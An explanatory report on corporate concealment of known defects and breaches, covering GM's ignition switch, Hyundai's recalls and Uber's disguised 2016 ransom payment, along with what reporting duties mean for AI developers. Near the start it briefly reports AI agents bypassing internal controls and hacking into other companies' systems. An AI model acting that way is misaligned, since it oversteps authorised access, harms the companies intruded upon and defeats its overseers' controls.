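# Corporate concealment of known safety failures and data breaches, and what it implies for AI developers

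## What counts as concealment, and how reporting deadlines work

In 2016 hackers copied the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber. The company paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that falsely described the theft as security research, as Judge McKeown recounted in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). Hyundai recalled cars whose engines could stall on the road in 2015 and 2017. The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, thought the recalls came later than the law allowed, and the two sides settled the dispute in a *Consent Order*.

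A company can conceal a dangerous product or a stolen database because it usually learns of the problem before anyone outside does. Customers, investors and regulators such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) depend on the company to tell them, so US law contains many duties to report. The question of how far those duties apply to AI developers drew attention in July 2026, when OpenAI said that its agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on computers, had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of the startup Hugging Face. Anthropic has also reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies during security tests. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviewed the existing rules for Reuters and found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has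 not yet caused concrete harm.

Concealment means withholding or misstating a known failure when a law, a regulator's question or the company's own past statement calls for disclosure. A company that stays silent without any such reason to disclose may be behaving badly, but it is not concealing anything in this sense. Uber had two reasons to disclose its new breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was already investigating an earlier breach of the same kind. Uber had also told the commission that it encrypted its stored data, and the new breach showed that some of it was unencrypted.

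Delay is a wider term than concealment. It covers any late disclosure, whether or not anyone meant to hide the facts, so a concealment that eventually comes out is also a delay. A company that has failed to notice a problem isn't concealing it, though it may be at fault for not looking.

A case that starts as neglect can become concealment once enough people understand the problem. General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Anton Valukas, a former US attorney whom GM paid to investigate, found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*. Fifteen months later, federal prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Valukas was explaining the whole decade and the charge covered only spring 2012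 to February 2014. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he also told the Senate that judging criminal culpability was a matter for others.

### How a company can know something

The difficulty is deciding who counts as "enough people." Saying that a company knew something means that particular people knew it or particular records contained it, so the date of knowledge depends on which people are counted.

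The date GM knew about its ignition switch defect varies by about ten years, depending on whose knowledge counts. Engineers knew before the switch went into production in 2002 that it turned too easily, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). One of them approved it anyway, and the colleagues who later investigated the cars did not learn of that approval until 2013, Valukas testified. By 2011, GM's outside lawyers had warned that the company might owe punitive damages for leaving the problem so long. By spring 2012, certain supervisors and attorneys knew that the switch could stop airbags from deploying. Chief executive Mary Barra and other senior officials knew few details, according to Insurance Journal's (2014) summary of the Valukas report.

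Under the principle of *respondeat superior*, a company is criminally liable for an offence that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors must normally show that a single employee both committed the offence and had the required state of mind. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives an example in which no single employee meets that test. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but doesn't know about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has knowingly lied.

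A federal appeals court offered a way round this in 1987, in a case against the Bank of New England. A customer had moved more than $10,000 in cash on single visits by splitting the sum into smaller transactions, and the bank had not filed the legally required reports. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all three parts, and the appeals court approved that instruction. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. Connor Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, writes that most federal circuits have adopted it but that courts seldom use it. Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises companies, doubt that the doctrine decided even the 1987 case, because the court also had evidence that a head teller knew about the rule and once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer".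 In 2015 a judge let prosecutors charge Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, based on what its employees had done collectively. But at trial the jury was told that the company had acted wilfully only if some particular employee had.

Adding up what employees know can lead to convicting a company in which nobody did anything wrong. Elliott imagines a tax preparer who files a false return in good faith because the colleague who knew better was out sick. But if knowledge is not added up, a company could divide its work so that no one ever knows enough to be guilty. Elliott proposes asking whether the company's internal controls could gather and act on the information the law required, rather than what the company "thought". This test seems to suit reporting duties especially well, since the law already specifies the information.

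Federal prosecutors are moving the other way. In December 2025, two senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they can also charge an individual. Nyquist and colleagues warn that prosecutors may still treat deliberate walls between departments as evidence of intent. But a federal criminal case now looks harder to bring if a developer's safety researchers, security staff and lawyers each know only part of what happened in an incident, and no one divided the information on purpose.

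Regulators often set a much lower bar because they want to get the information quickly rather than punish a state of mind. Under *Imputed knowledge* (2014), a rule of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a firm has reportable information as soon as it reaches a single employee, such as an engineer, who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The CPSC then ordinarily allows at most five days for the information to get from that employee to the chief executive or whoever handles reporting.

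Telling the chief executive also doesn't satisfy a duty to report to someone outside the company. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, told the chief executive that the hackers had signed nondisclosure agreements, but he did not tell the general counsel. He later argued on appeal that because he had told the chief executive, he had not caused Uber's failure to inform the FTC. Judge McKeown rejected that argument in a footnote.

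### Time to detect, time to recognise, time to tell

A single figure for the delay between an event and its disclosure doesn't show where the delay occurred, so it helps to split it into three intervals. The time to detect runs from the event until anyone in the company first notices it. The time to recognise runs from then until the company accepts that the event is serious or reportable. The time to tell runs from recognition until the company informs a given audience, and it can differ for a regulator, the people affected and the public.

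Suppose thieves copy a company's customer records on day 0. On day 40 an engineer sees odd traffic in a log and reports it to the security team. On day 55 the head of security accepts that the records were stolen. The company tells the state attorney general on day 62 and its customers on day 85. The time to detect is 40 days and the time to recognise is another 15. Counted from recognition, the time to tell the regulator is 7 days and the time to tell customers is 30. If the law allows 30 days from recognition, the company tells customers on the last permitted day, but if the 30 days run from when the engineer saw the traffic, the same notice is 15 days late.

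The intervals also point to different faults. A long time to detect suggests poor monitoring, while a long time to tell suggests a decision to wait. That decision may be concealment, or it may have a good reason, such as closing a security hole before other attackers hear of it. The time to recognise is the hardest to interpret. GM's engineers knew from the start of production that the switch could cut the engine of a moving car, but those who looked into the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would then fail too, so they classified the problem as one of customer convenience and argued about the cost of a fix. Valukas attributes this to ignorance, but the same interval can also lengthen because people avoid reaching a conclusion that would trigger a legal deadline, and the two look alike from outside. The sections on individual companies below use these three intervals.

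### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has five parts: who must report, to whom, what starts the deadline, how long the deadline runs, and the penalty for a violation. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with GM lays out all five for cars. The manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners, purchasers and dealers. The deadline starts when the manufacturer itself decides in good faith that a defect relates to safety, and the report to NHTSA is due within five working days. In 2014 the maximum penalty was $7,000 per violation, with each vehicle counting as a separate violation, and $35 million for a related series of violations.

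A manufacturer reached that ceiling at 5,000 vehicles. GM's recall covered about 2.19 million in the United States, so the maximum fine, which GM paid, came to roughly $16 a car.

Criminal prosecution can increase what a company pays. In 2015 GM paid a further $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays, admits facts and meets conditions. GM's agreement ran for three years and required an independent monitor. Much of what the public knows about corporate concealment comes from the statements of fact attached to such agreements, which the company has admitted without a jury testing them.

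The duty to disclose usually falls on the company rather than its staff, but staff can still be liable for causing the company to break it. Sullivan argued that he personally owed the FTC no disclosure. McKeown did not decide whether that was right, and upheld his conviction because the jury must in any case have found that he wilfully caused Uber to break its own duty.

Of the five parts, the trigger gives a company the most discretion. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) starts the five-working-day deadline when a defect "has been determined to be safety related". Read literally, the rule sets no deadline for making that determination, and the manufacturer decides when to make it.

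In Hyundai's case, NHTSA raised the engine problem with the company in June 2015. Hyundai replied that it did not consider the problem a safety matter, because noise and warning lights were prompting drivers to bring their cars in. After further talks in August, its technical committee decided on 2 September to issue a recall, and Hyundai filed its report on 10 September, five working days later excluding Labor Day. It decided on the second recall on 24 March 2017 and filed on 31 March, again five working days later, so both reports met the deadline as literally worded.

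NHTSA nevertheless asserted that both recalls were untimely, because it read the five days as starting when a manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. Hyundai disagreed but settled for a penalty of $140 million. It had to pay $54 million within 60 days and spend $40 million on its own safety testing and data analysis, while NHTSA held the other $46 million in reserve in case of further violations. The settlement also covered alleged inaccuracies in Hyundai's reports, so it is unknown how much of the penalty was for lateness alone. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on NHTSA's reading in this dispute.

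The agency has tried to close the gap in other ways. GM staff had delayed the recall until they could, in the prosecutors' words, "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem, and had kept the inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process. NHTSA therefore barred GM from postponing a recall meeting just because it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy, and that commitment continues after the order's three-year term ends. O. Kevin Vincent, then the agency's chief counsel, gave the wider industry a similar warning. According to the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, he said that a manufacturer cannot put off a finding while committees consider the problem, or use its lawyers to hide what it knows.

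A manufacturer's first report needs only its name, the vehicles concerned and a description of the defect and its risk, so a lack of other details doesn't justify failing to report. The full report must include a chronology of the events that led to the decision, with the dates on which warranty claims and field reports came in. The manufacturer therefore has to supply much of the evidence of its own delay, but only after it has decided to report.

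### The main kinds of duty

Product-defect laws require manufacturers to warn regulators and users about dangerous goods. For consumer products, the CPSC requires first notice within 24 hours, a stricter deadline than the one for cars.

Personal-data laws require companies to tell people when certain information about them is exposed or stolen. All 50 US states have such a law, but there is no comprehensive federal one. California passed the first in 2002 and Alabama the last in 2018, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Most of the state laws define personal information narrowly, because legislators wrote them mainly to warn people about identity theft.

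Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, counts 20 states that set a deadline in days for telling consumers about a breach. Five of them, including California and New York, allow 30 days, ten allow 45 and five allow 60. The other 31 jurisdictions use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay", which are hard to enforce. Thirty-six of the 51 jurisdictions require a report to the attorney general or another state agency, but only 21 publish the reports they receive in a searchable form. Twenty-four let individuals sue over a failure to notify.

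California also had a vague standard until it adopted a 30-day limit in 2025. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse looked at California notices from 2020 to 2025 that gave the dates of both the breach and the notice, and found that only about 10% were sent within 30 days of the breach. This figure makes companies look slower to notify people than they were, because it includes the time they took to detect the breach. A company that discovered a breach after two months would miss the 30-day mark even if it notified its customers the same day.

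Investor-protection rules require public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. As with cars, the deadline starts when the company makes its own finding.

Reporting duties specific to AI incidents are the newest and most limited. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state. Congress is considering bills but has not passed a general reporting system. Older duties still apply to AI companies, so an agent that exposes personal data can trigger state breach laws, as any other intrusion can. The FTC can also act against a developer that misrepresents the safety of its systems. But Merken and Scarcella point out that a company may have no clear obligation to tell the public about alarming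 behaviour in a test if there was no data breach, no effect on investors and no injured consumer.

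## General Motors and the ignition switch, 2001 to 2014

On 7 February 2014 GM recalled about 700,000 small cars whose engines could switch off on the road. By March the recall had grown to more than 2 million cars. The models included the Saturn Ion, launched in 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt, launched in 2004, which GM marketed to young first-time buyers as affordable and safe. The fullest dated account of what GM's staff knew is a statement of facts that the company admitted in 2015. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York attached it to its *Verified Complaint* (2015).

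### How the switch failed

An ignition key turns between positions such as Off, Accessory and Run. Inside GM's switch, a spring pressed a small plunger into a notch that held the key in Run. The longer the plunger, the harder the key was to turn. GM specified a torque of 20 newton-centimetres, give or take 5. The lower limit of 15 is roughly the twist that a 150-gram weight exerts at the end of a 10-centimetre lever. In February 2002 an engineer at Delphi, which made the switch, reported readings as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

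A knee or a heavy key ring could therefore turn the key to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so if the car then crashed, the front airbags could fail to deploy.

Drivers noticed the stalls at once, but the airbag failure showed up only in a crash. Even then it was hard to see in an Ion, because the Ion's module stopped recording when it lost power. The Cobalt's module recorded the switch's position, and much of the evidence that eventually exposed the defect came from Cobalts.

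### Why GM treated a stall as an inconvenience

Delphi's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly scored the switch "Not OK". Delphi warned that bringing it up to specification would strain other parts of the switch, add cost and cause delay. Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the part, did not want to risk its electrical performance or the production schedule. He called the switch "the switch from hell" and told Delphi to carry on. In March 2002 he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt.

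Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon reported stalls, and in November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) found that by March 2005 GM's engineers were ready to present two "best solutions" to a review committee, but neither improved the switch itself. The engineers closed the inquiry that month without acting. They judged that every option would take too long, cost too much and still not fully stop the key from turning, so none made "an acceptable business case".

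One option GM rejected was a new key. The key ring hung from a slot in the key's head, where it could slide to one side and pull on the key like a lever. Replacing the slot with a small hole would have shortened the lever and prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car. In a second inquiry in May 2005, GM adopted the new key and then dropped it, although it was already buying back Cobalts from customers because of the fault. GM made the change for the 2010 model year.

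The cost argument could prevail only because GM had classed the stalls as an inconvenience. Valukas wrote that this decision "directly impacted the level of urgency" (quoted in MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). One manager, responsible for the Cobalt's performance, objected that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but even he was not thinking about airbags.

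Whether GM could honestly have seen a stall as harmless is disputed. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that stalling had led to more than 300 recalls, and that GM itself had lost a court case over loss of power on the road. But GM staff were lobbying NHTSA on the question in 2005, and the regulator agreed that stalls were not necessarily safety defects. GM's position became much harder to defend in March 2010, when the company recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect on its own. The ignition switch fault disabled power steering and other systems, but GM did not recall the cars affected by it at that time.

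In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then acknowledged the problem in a press statement, advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, and told a newspaper that it saw no safety concern. Prosecutors later treated that assurance as a false statement that GM had a duty to correct.

GM also dropped the word "stall" from its advice to dealers. Its first notice, in February 2005, warned of a possible stall, but the fuller bulletin that replaced it did not use the word, so a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. According to the statement of facts, a senior manager in product investigations, the group responsible for cars already on the road, ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. The bulletin told dealers to offer customers who complained an insert that changed the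 slot in the key to a hole. Only about 430 customers received one between 2005 and 2014.

### A new part with the old number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a switch with a longer plunger for new cars, but GM did nothing about the cars it had already sold. DeGiorgio kept the old part number, against GM's usual practice, so nobody could tell a good switch from a bad one without taking it apart.

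The unchanged part number confused GM's investigators for years. They could see that airbags were failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, yet the switches were identical on paper. When an investigator asked DeGiorgio in early 2012 what might have changed, he said that nothing relevant had changed. DeGiorgio has denied wrongdoing and said that the press "crucified" him (Aubernon, 2014, *DeGiorgio*).

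Other GM engineers also knew of the change and could have cleared up the confusion. One recorded the change in March 2007 in the file of an unrelated inquiry. GM vice president Godown (2014) told Congress in *GM's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* that the company also kept a database of design changes, which investigators could search at the time.

### How the facts came out

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to deploy. In October 2006 two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin. The police officer who examined the car wrote in February 2007 that the ignition appeared to have been in the accessory position, which had kept the airbags from deploying. Two months later researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion and cited a GM dealer bulletin.

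NHTSA asked GM that spring about the number of airbag complaints in Cobalts and Ions. GM put the matter into the first stage of its recall process in May 2007 but then did not pursue it. Godown told Congress that the engineer scheduled to present it did not remember being involved. GM staff said NHTSA had made no formal request and had not asked them to report back. Another engineer, an airbag specialist who worked mainly with GM's lawyers, began tracking the crashes.

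In May 2009 the company that supplied the airbag module examined one from a fatal crash. It told several GM employees, including an in-house lawyer, that the module had recorded the ignition switch as Off at one point. This was one of two possible explanations for why the airbags failed. By early 2011 GM's lawyers had seen several such cases and knew they might face punitive damages. That July some of them took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the product investigations group. The group assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by the following March.

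At a salvage yard in spring 2012, an engineer noticed how little effort it took to turn a Cobalt's key. The group measured the force with fish-weighing scales from a bait and tackle shop. On 22 May they repeated the test with proper equipment and found that most of the cars from model years 2003 to 2007 took less force than GM's specification required.

GM still could not explain why later cars were better. The answer came from a lawsuit over a woman's death in Georgia in 2010. An expert hired by her family's lawyer had taken apart and compared two switches. On 29 April 2013 the lawyer questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-ray photographs of the switch from her 2005 Cobalt and one from a later model. The plunger in hers was much shorter. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change that would explain the difference. The next day he took apart two switches himself, saw the difference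 and realised that he must have authorised the change. By his account, he told two superiors, who advised him to leave it to the legal department.

GM responded by hiring its own expert, and its investigator paused his own work. By July the expert had confirmed the finding. GM's outside lawyers then advised settling the Georgia case, because the family's lawyer could argue compellingly that GM had known of a safety defect for nine years and "essentially has done nothing" about it. GM settled for $5 million in August. It began its formal recall process in November, after Delphi produced documents proving the 2006 change. A committee of three vice presidents approved the recall on 31 January 2014. The first recall left out the Ion, and GM added it and other models only after heavy criticism in the press.

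### Where the twelve years went

Engineers knew the switch was weak before the first Ion went on sale, so that defect has no detection time to measure. The three intervals below instead track the airbag failure, which did take time to detect.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | July 2004, first fatal crash in the statement of facts | May 2009, module supplier's report | 4 years 10 months |
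| Time to recognise | May 2009 | May 2012, second salvage-yard test | 3 years |
| Time to tell NHTSA and the public | May 2012 | 7 February 2014 | About 20 months |

The first two dates are debatable because some GM employees understood by 2001 that turning the switch off would disable the airbags. The company arguably knew this before anyone died but failed to connect it to the stalls.

Fourteen of the 15 deaths that GM had acknowledged by 2015 came before the last interval began. In that sense, more people died because GM was slow to understand the problem than because it withheld what it knew. But much of the harm came after the 2009 warning. Of the 399 claims that GM's compensation fund accepted, 271 arose from accidents on or after 10 July 2009, according to the fund's final report, reprinted by Autoblog (2015).

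NHTSA's five-working-day reporting deadline applied only to the very end of this history, because it runs from the determination that a defect is safety related. The limit dates back to at least 1971, when the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*). At GM, only the three vice presidents could make the determination, and no employee had authority to report a defect without their vote. They voted on a Friday, and GM told NHTSA the following Friday, the fifth working day.

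GM therefore met its deadline under the literal wording, much as Hyundai did. Prosecutors instead counted from spring 2012, when GM's safety director and a senior safety lawyer knew that the switch could disable airbags. GM admitted that it was about 20 months late by this count.

### Neglect or a scheme to conceal

Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. Valukas said that problems at GM passed through "an astonishing number of committees" with no identifiable decision-maker, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Chief executive Mary Barra told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan but nobody intends to carry it out. Some staff took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers did not want them to, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors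 Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. One employee was reluctant to press safety concerns because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

Valukas testified in June 2014 that a cover-up would mean someone knew information concerned safety and deliberately concealed it. He said he had found nobody who did this with the Cobalt. The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the hearing as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

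Valukas's evidence came mostly from inside GM. He had written to the main lawyers suing the company, including those in the case that exposed the two switches, but none replied. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) that he had produced "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". Prosecutors addressed the 2015 agreement to Valukas and two colleagues as GM's attorneys, so he was not a neutral party by the end.

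The prosecutors drew on much of the same material, since GM had given them the findings of its internal investigation. Their case rests on what particular people did after spring 2012. In 2012, GM's staff knew the switch could kill but kept it out of the first stage of the recall process, even though they had promptly put it there in 2005, when they thought it was harmless.

Meanwhile GM was reassuring the regulator. In October 2012, five months after staff had identified the defect, the safety director and others told NHTSA that GM's recall process was methodical and efficient. In July 2013 an NHTSA official accused GM of being "slow to act" on safety defects in general. At another meeting with the agency on 7 November 2013, GM presented figures showing that it took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a matter entered the formal process. The ignition switch had entered that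 process two days earlier, and GM took 87 days to decide on that recall.

GM's managers waited because they wanted enough replacement parts, a repair that customers would accept and a full explanation of why only older cars were affected. In December 2013 the director of the recall process argued against announcing a defect that GM could not yet fix. That was a real difficulty, but it didn't justify silence. A first report did not require those answers, and GM could have told owners to remove everything else from their key rings, as it had in 2005. Instead its dealers kept selling used cars with the bad switch until about May 2013. About 800 people bought one of these cars, which GM had certified as passing a safety check that included the ignition.

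Valukas's account and the prosecutors' can both be true of the years before 2012. They are hard to reconcile after that, because the safety director knew of a dangerous defect and met with NHTSA without mentioning it. That appears to fit Valukas's own definition of a cover-up. The accounts agree only if "cover-up" means a plan to bury the facts for good, and there is little sign of such a plan, because by December 2013 everyone involved understood that a recall was inevitable. The evidence better supports the prosecutors' account of the last 20 months, since GM admitted the facts behind it, though it did so as part of a bargain.

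Neither account fully explains why the word "stall" was missing. The manager who removed it in 2005 was hiding something from the regulator, but he seems to have believed at the time that what he hid was harmless.

### What the delay cost

GM's count of 15 deaths covers only crashes in which the switch may have stopped a front airbag from opening. Its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, paid for 124 deaths out of 473 claimed. The fund used a looser standard of proof and also accepted claims for pedestrians and people in other cars. Feinberg's staff did no engineering analysis of whether the switch had caused a particular crash. They also ignored driver error, although 92 of the 124 death claims involved factors such as speeding, alcohol or an unworn seat belt.

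The number of people the switch killed is unknown. CNNMoney (2015) reported that the switch had "killed 124 people", but the fund did not establish that. GM's figure may be too low, because the company was facing lawsuits when it produced it.

The fund offered $594.5 million in total and at least $1 million for each death, and people who accepted gave up their right to sue. With the $900 million forfeiture and other expenses, GM's costs from the switch passed $2 billion (Shepardson, 2015, *GM fund approves $594.5 million in ignition claims*). Members of Congress put the price of a better switch at 57 cents (AP, 2014, *Congress Demands Answers From GM's CEO On Defect*). At that price, switches for the 2.19 million US cars in the recall would have cost about $1.2 million, and the improved key would have cost less than $2.2 million. GM's eventual costs were roughly a thousand times larger. This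 comparison somewhat understates the cost of an early fix because it leaves out the labour of repairing cars already on the road.

GM could afford these payments. At the June 2014 hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky called the regulator's $35 million fine a slap on the wrist, comparing it with GM's annual revenue of more than $150 billion. At that rate, GM took in $35 million about every two hours and $2 billion about every five days. Comparing the payments with revenue rather than profit understates their effect on GM, but the fine alone could hardly have deterred a company of that size.

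The independent monitor had to review the practices that had failed and report to prosecutors at least every four months. The review included checking whether GM corrected its past safety statements, whether its lawyers shared evidence from lawsuits with the people who decided on recalls, and how it dealt with known defects in certified used cars.

GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product-liability lawyer. Barra said some had acted wrongly and others "didn't do enough", Fortune (2014) reported. GM disciplined five others, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*.

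Prosecutors charged only the company, although the agreement left them free to charge individuals. The law made individuals hard to charge. Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline, so prosecutors had to rely on general laws against fraud and concealing facts from the government. The duty to report also fell on GM, not on its employees.

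## Uber's hidden 2016 data breach and the conviction of its security chief

Unlike GM, Uber avoided a criminal charge by reaching an agreement with prosecutors. But its chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, went to trial, while no GM employees were charged. In October 2022, a San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. According to Tech Newsday's *Former Uber CSO sentenced to probation for data breach cover-up*, this was the first criminal prosecution of a company official over a data breach.

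### Two breaches of the same kind

In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's storage on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The key gave access to files on tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC began investigating Uber's data security in March 2015, and a month later Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked in a computer-hacking unit. In May the FTC formally demanded information from Uber, including about any other unauthorised access to users' personal information, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (2022).

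Sullivan played a large part in Uber's response. He gave a presentation to the FTC's staff in March 2016 and supervised at least two of the company's official statements. On 4 November 2016 he testified under oath about Uber's security, including how it stored access keys and encrypted data.

Ten days later Sullivan received an email from hackers. In October they had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found AWS keys in the code and downloaded records on about 57 million users. Tech Newsday puts the split at 50 million customers and 7 million drivers. The records included the 600,000 licence numbers. The hackers wanted a large payment for deleting the data. Sullivan's staff quickly confirmed that the theft was real.

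The staff's running log of the incident shows that they saw the problem with the FTC at once. They wrote in one entry that Sullivan "was just deposed on this specific topic". Sullivan added that the breach might "play very badly based on previous assertions", and a witness took "previous assertions" to mean what Uber had told the FTC about data access and encryption. Judge William Orrick (2023), who presided over the trial, described this evidence in an order that appears in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Sullivan also told one of his direct reports, "This can't get out."

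Uber took a few weeks to detect the breach, and only did so because the hackers got in touch. Within about a day, by 15 November, Sullivan knew that an unauthorised person had compromised Uber's accounts and might have acquired data. Uber then took about a year to tell the FTC and the public. Unlike GM's engineers, Uber's staff understood what had happened almost immediately, so nearly all of the delay was in disclosing it.

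### How a ransom became a bug bounty

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays outsiders for privately reporting a security flaw, so that it can fix the flaw before a criminal uses it. Uber's public programme received more than 2,000 reports in its first 100 days. Uber fixed over 160 flaws and paid out more than $345,000, according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026). Uber paid roughly $2,000 a flaw on average, and its usual maximum was $10,000, but it paid these hackers $100,000.

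Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to Sullivan, was the main witness on how this came about, and he testified under a grant of immunity. Clark said that when the team learned about the licence numbers, Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark worked out a theory that Uber could avoid its disclosure duties by treating the hackers as its own employees or agents. He advised that this would hold if Uber secured the data, made sure it had gone no further and got the hackers to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Sullivan told him they would treat the incident as a bug bounty.

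Calling the payment a bounty mattered because the FTC had asked about unauthorised access. If the hackers were researchers working with Uber's permission, Uber arguably had nothing to report. The label also gave Uber an innocent explanation for a payment that otherwise looked like a ransom, and the bounty programme's usual confidentiality policy gave it a reason to keep quiet about the payment.

But the hackers had taken the data and were demanding money to delete it, which is extortion. In the nondisclosure agreement, they falsely promised that they "did not take or store any data". Clark testified that the wording was Sullivan's idea, and that when he told Sullivan it was wrong, Sullivan said it would stay. Uber paid the hackers in bitcoin in December 2016, then identified them in January 2017 and required them to sign again in their real names.

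Uber promised in return not to seek civil or criminal remedies unless the hackers had broken any of their promises. On a literal reading, they broke the promise about the data as they signed it, so the agreement secured their silence but gave them little protection.

Sullivan's lawyers, Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds (2023), argued in *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan* that the deal did what a security chief is supposed to do, because it kept the drivers' data from ever becoming public and no user came to harm. Orrick accepted at sentencing that Uber had successfully "bottled up" the breach. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Sullivan knew that the hackers were extorting other companies too, and after the cover-up began they broke into the training site Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data. An early report to the police might have prevented that, though nobody can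 say how quickly investigators would have found the hackers.

### What brought the facts out

Uber then reached a preliminary settlement with the FTC without mentioning the new breach. McKeown wrote for the appeals court that Sullivan had meanwhile approved further statements to the commission that the AWS data was encrypted. His lawyers, Cariello and colleagues, dispute his responsibility for these statements, saying that he had not drafted or signed Uber's submissions and had not even read some of them. Because McKeown was writing after a guilty verdict, she had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. Her account is therefore what the jury was entitled to believe, not an independent finding.

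The breach came out because Uber changed chief executives. Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Travis Kalanick in the autumn of 2017. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, an internal investigation into Kalanick then turned up the payment by chance.

Sullivan told Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, about the incident but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data and that Uber had paid them only after identifying them. One of Sullivan's staff had drafted a summary for Khosrowshahi, and Sullivan deleted the parts about personal information and how much data the hackers had taken. Prosecutors said he also lied to the outside lawyers Uber had hired to investigate. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan, and in November 2017 Uber disclosed the breach to the FTC and the public.

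The FTC withdrew its acceptance of the settlement, added the 2016 breach to its complaint, and drew up a new agreement that required more reporting from Uber. Uber also settled with the states. An outside lawyer's deposition had exposed the GM case, but no outsider was close to finding Uber's breach. The two hackers had promised silence, and the 57 million people affected had no way of knowing. If Kalanick had stayed, the breach might have remained secret for much longer.

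### The two crimes, element by element

No general federal law required companies to report breaches, so prosecutors had to charge two older and broader crimes. Obstruction of an agency proceeding carries up to five years in prison, and misprision of a felony carries up to three. The table matches each element of these crimes with evidence that Orrick or McKeown relied on.

| Crime | What prosecutors had to prove | Main evidence |
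|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | A federal agency had a proceeding under way | The FTC's investigation of Uber |
| Obstruction | Sullivan knew about it | He had testified in it ten days before the email |
| Obstruction | He intentionally and corruptly tried to influence or impede it | The bounty plan, the payment and the false nondisclosure agreement |
| Misprision | Somebody committed a federal felony | A hacker's guilty plea to computer crime |
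| Misprision | Sullivan knew that they had done so | He called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email a year later |
| Misprision | He knew that it was a federal felony | He had helped prosecute a hacking case himself |
| Misprision | He failed to notify the federal authorities | Nobody at Uber told them for a year |
| Misprision | He took an active step to conceal the felony | The payment and the hackers' promise of silence |

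"Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the legal definition includes withholding information. The attempt to obstruct did not have to succeed, and obstruction did not have to be Sullivan's main aim, as long as it was a substantial one.

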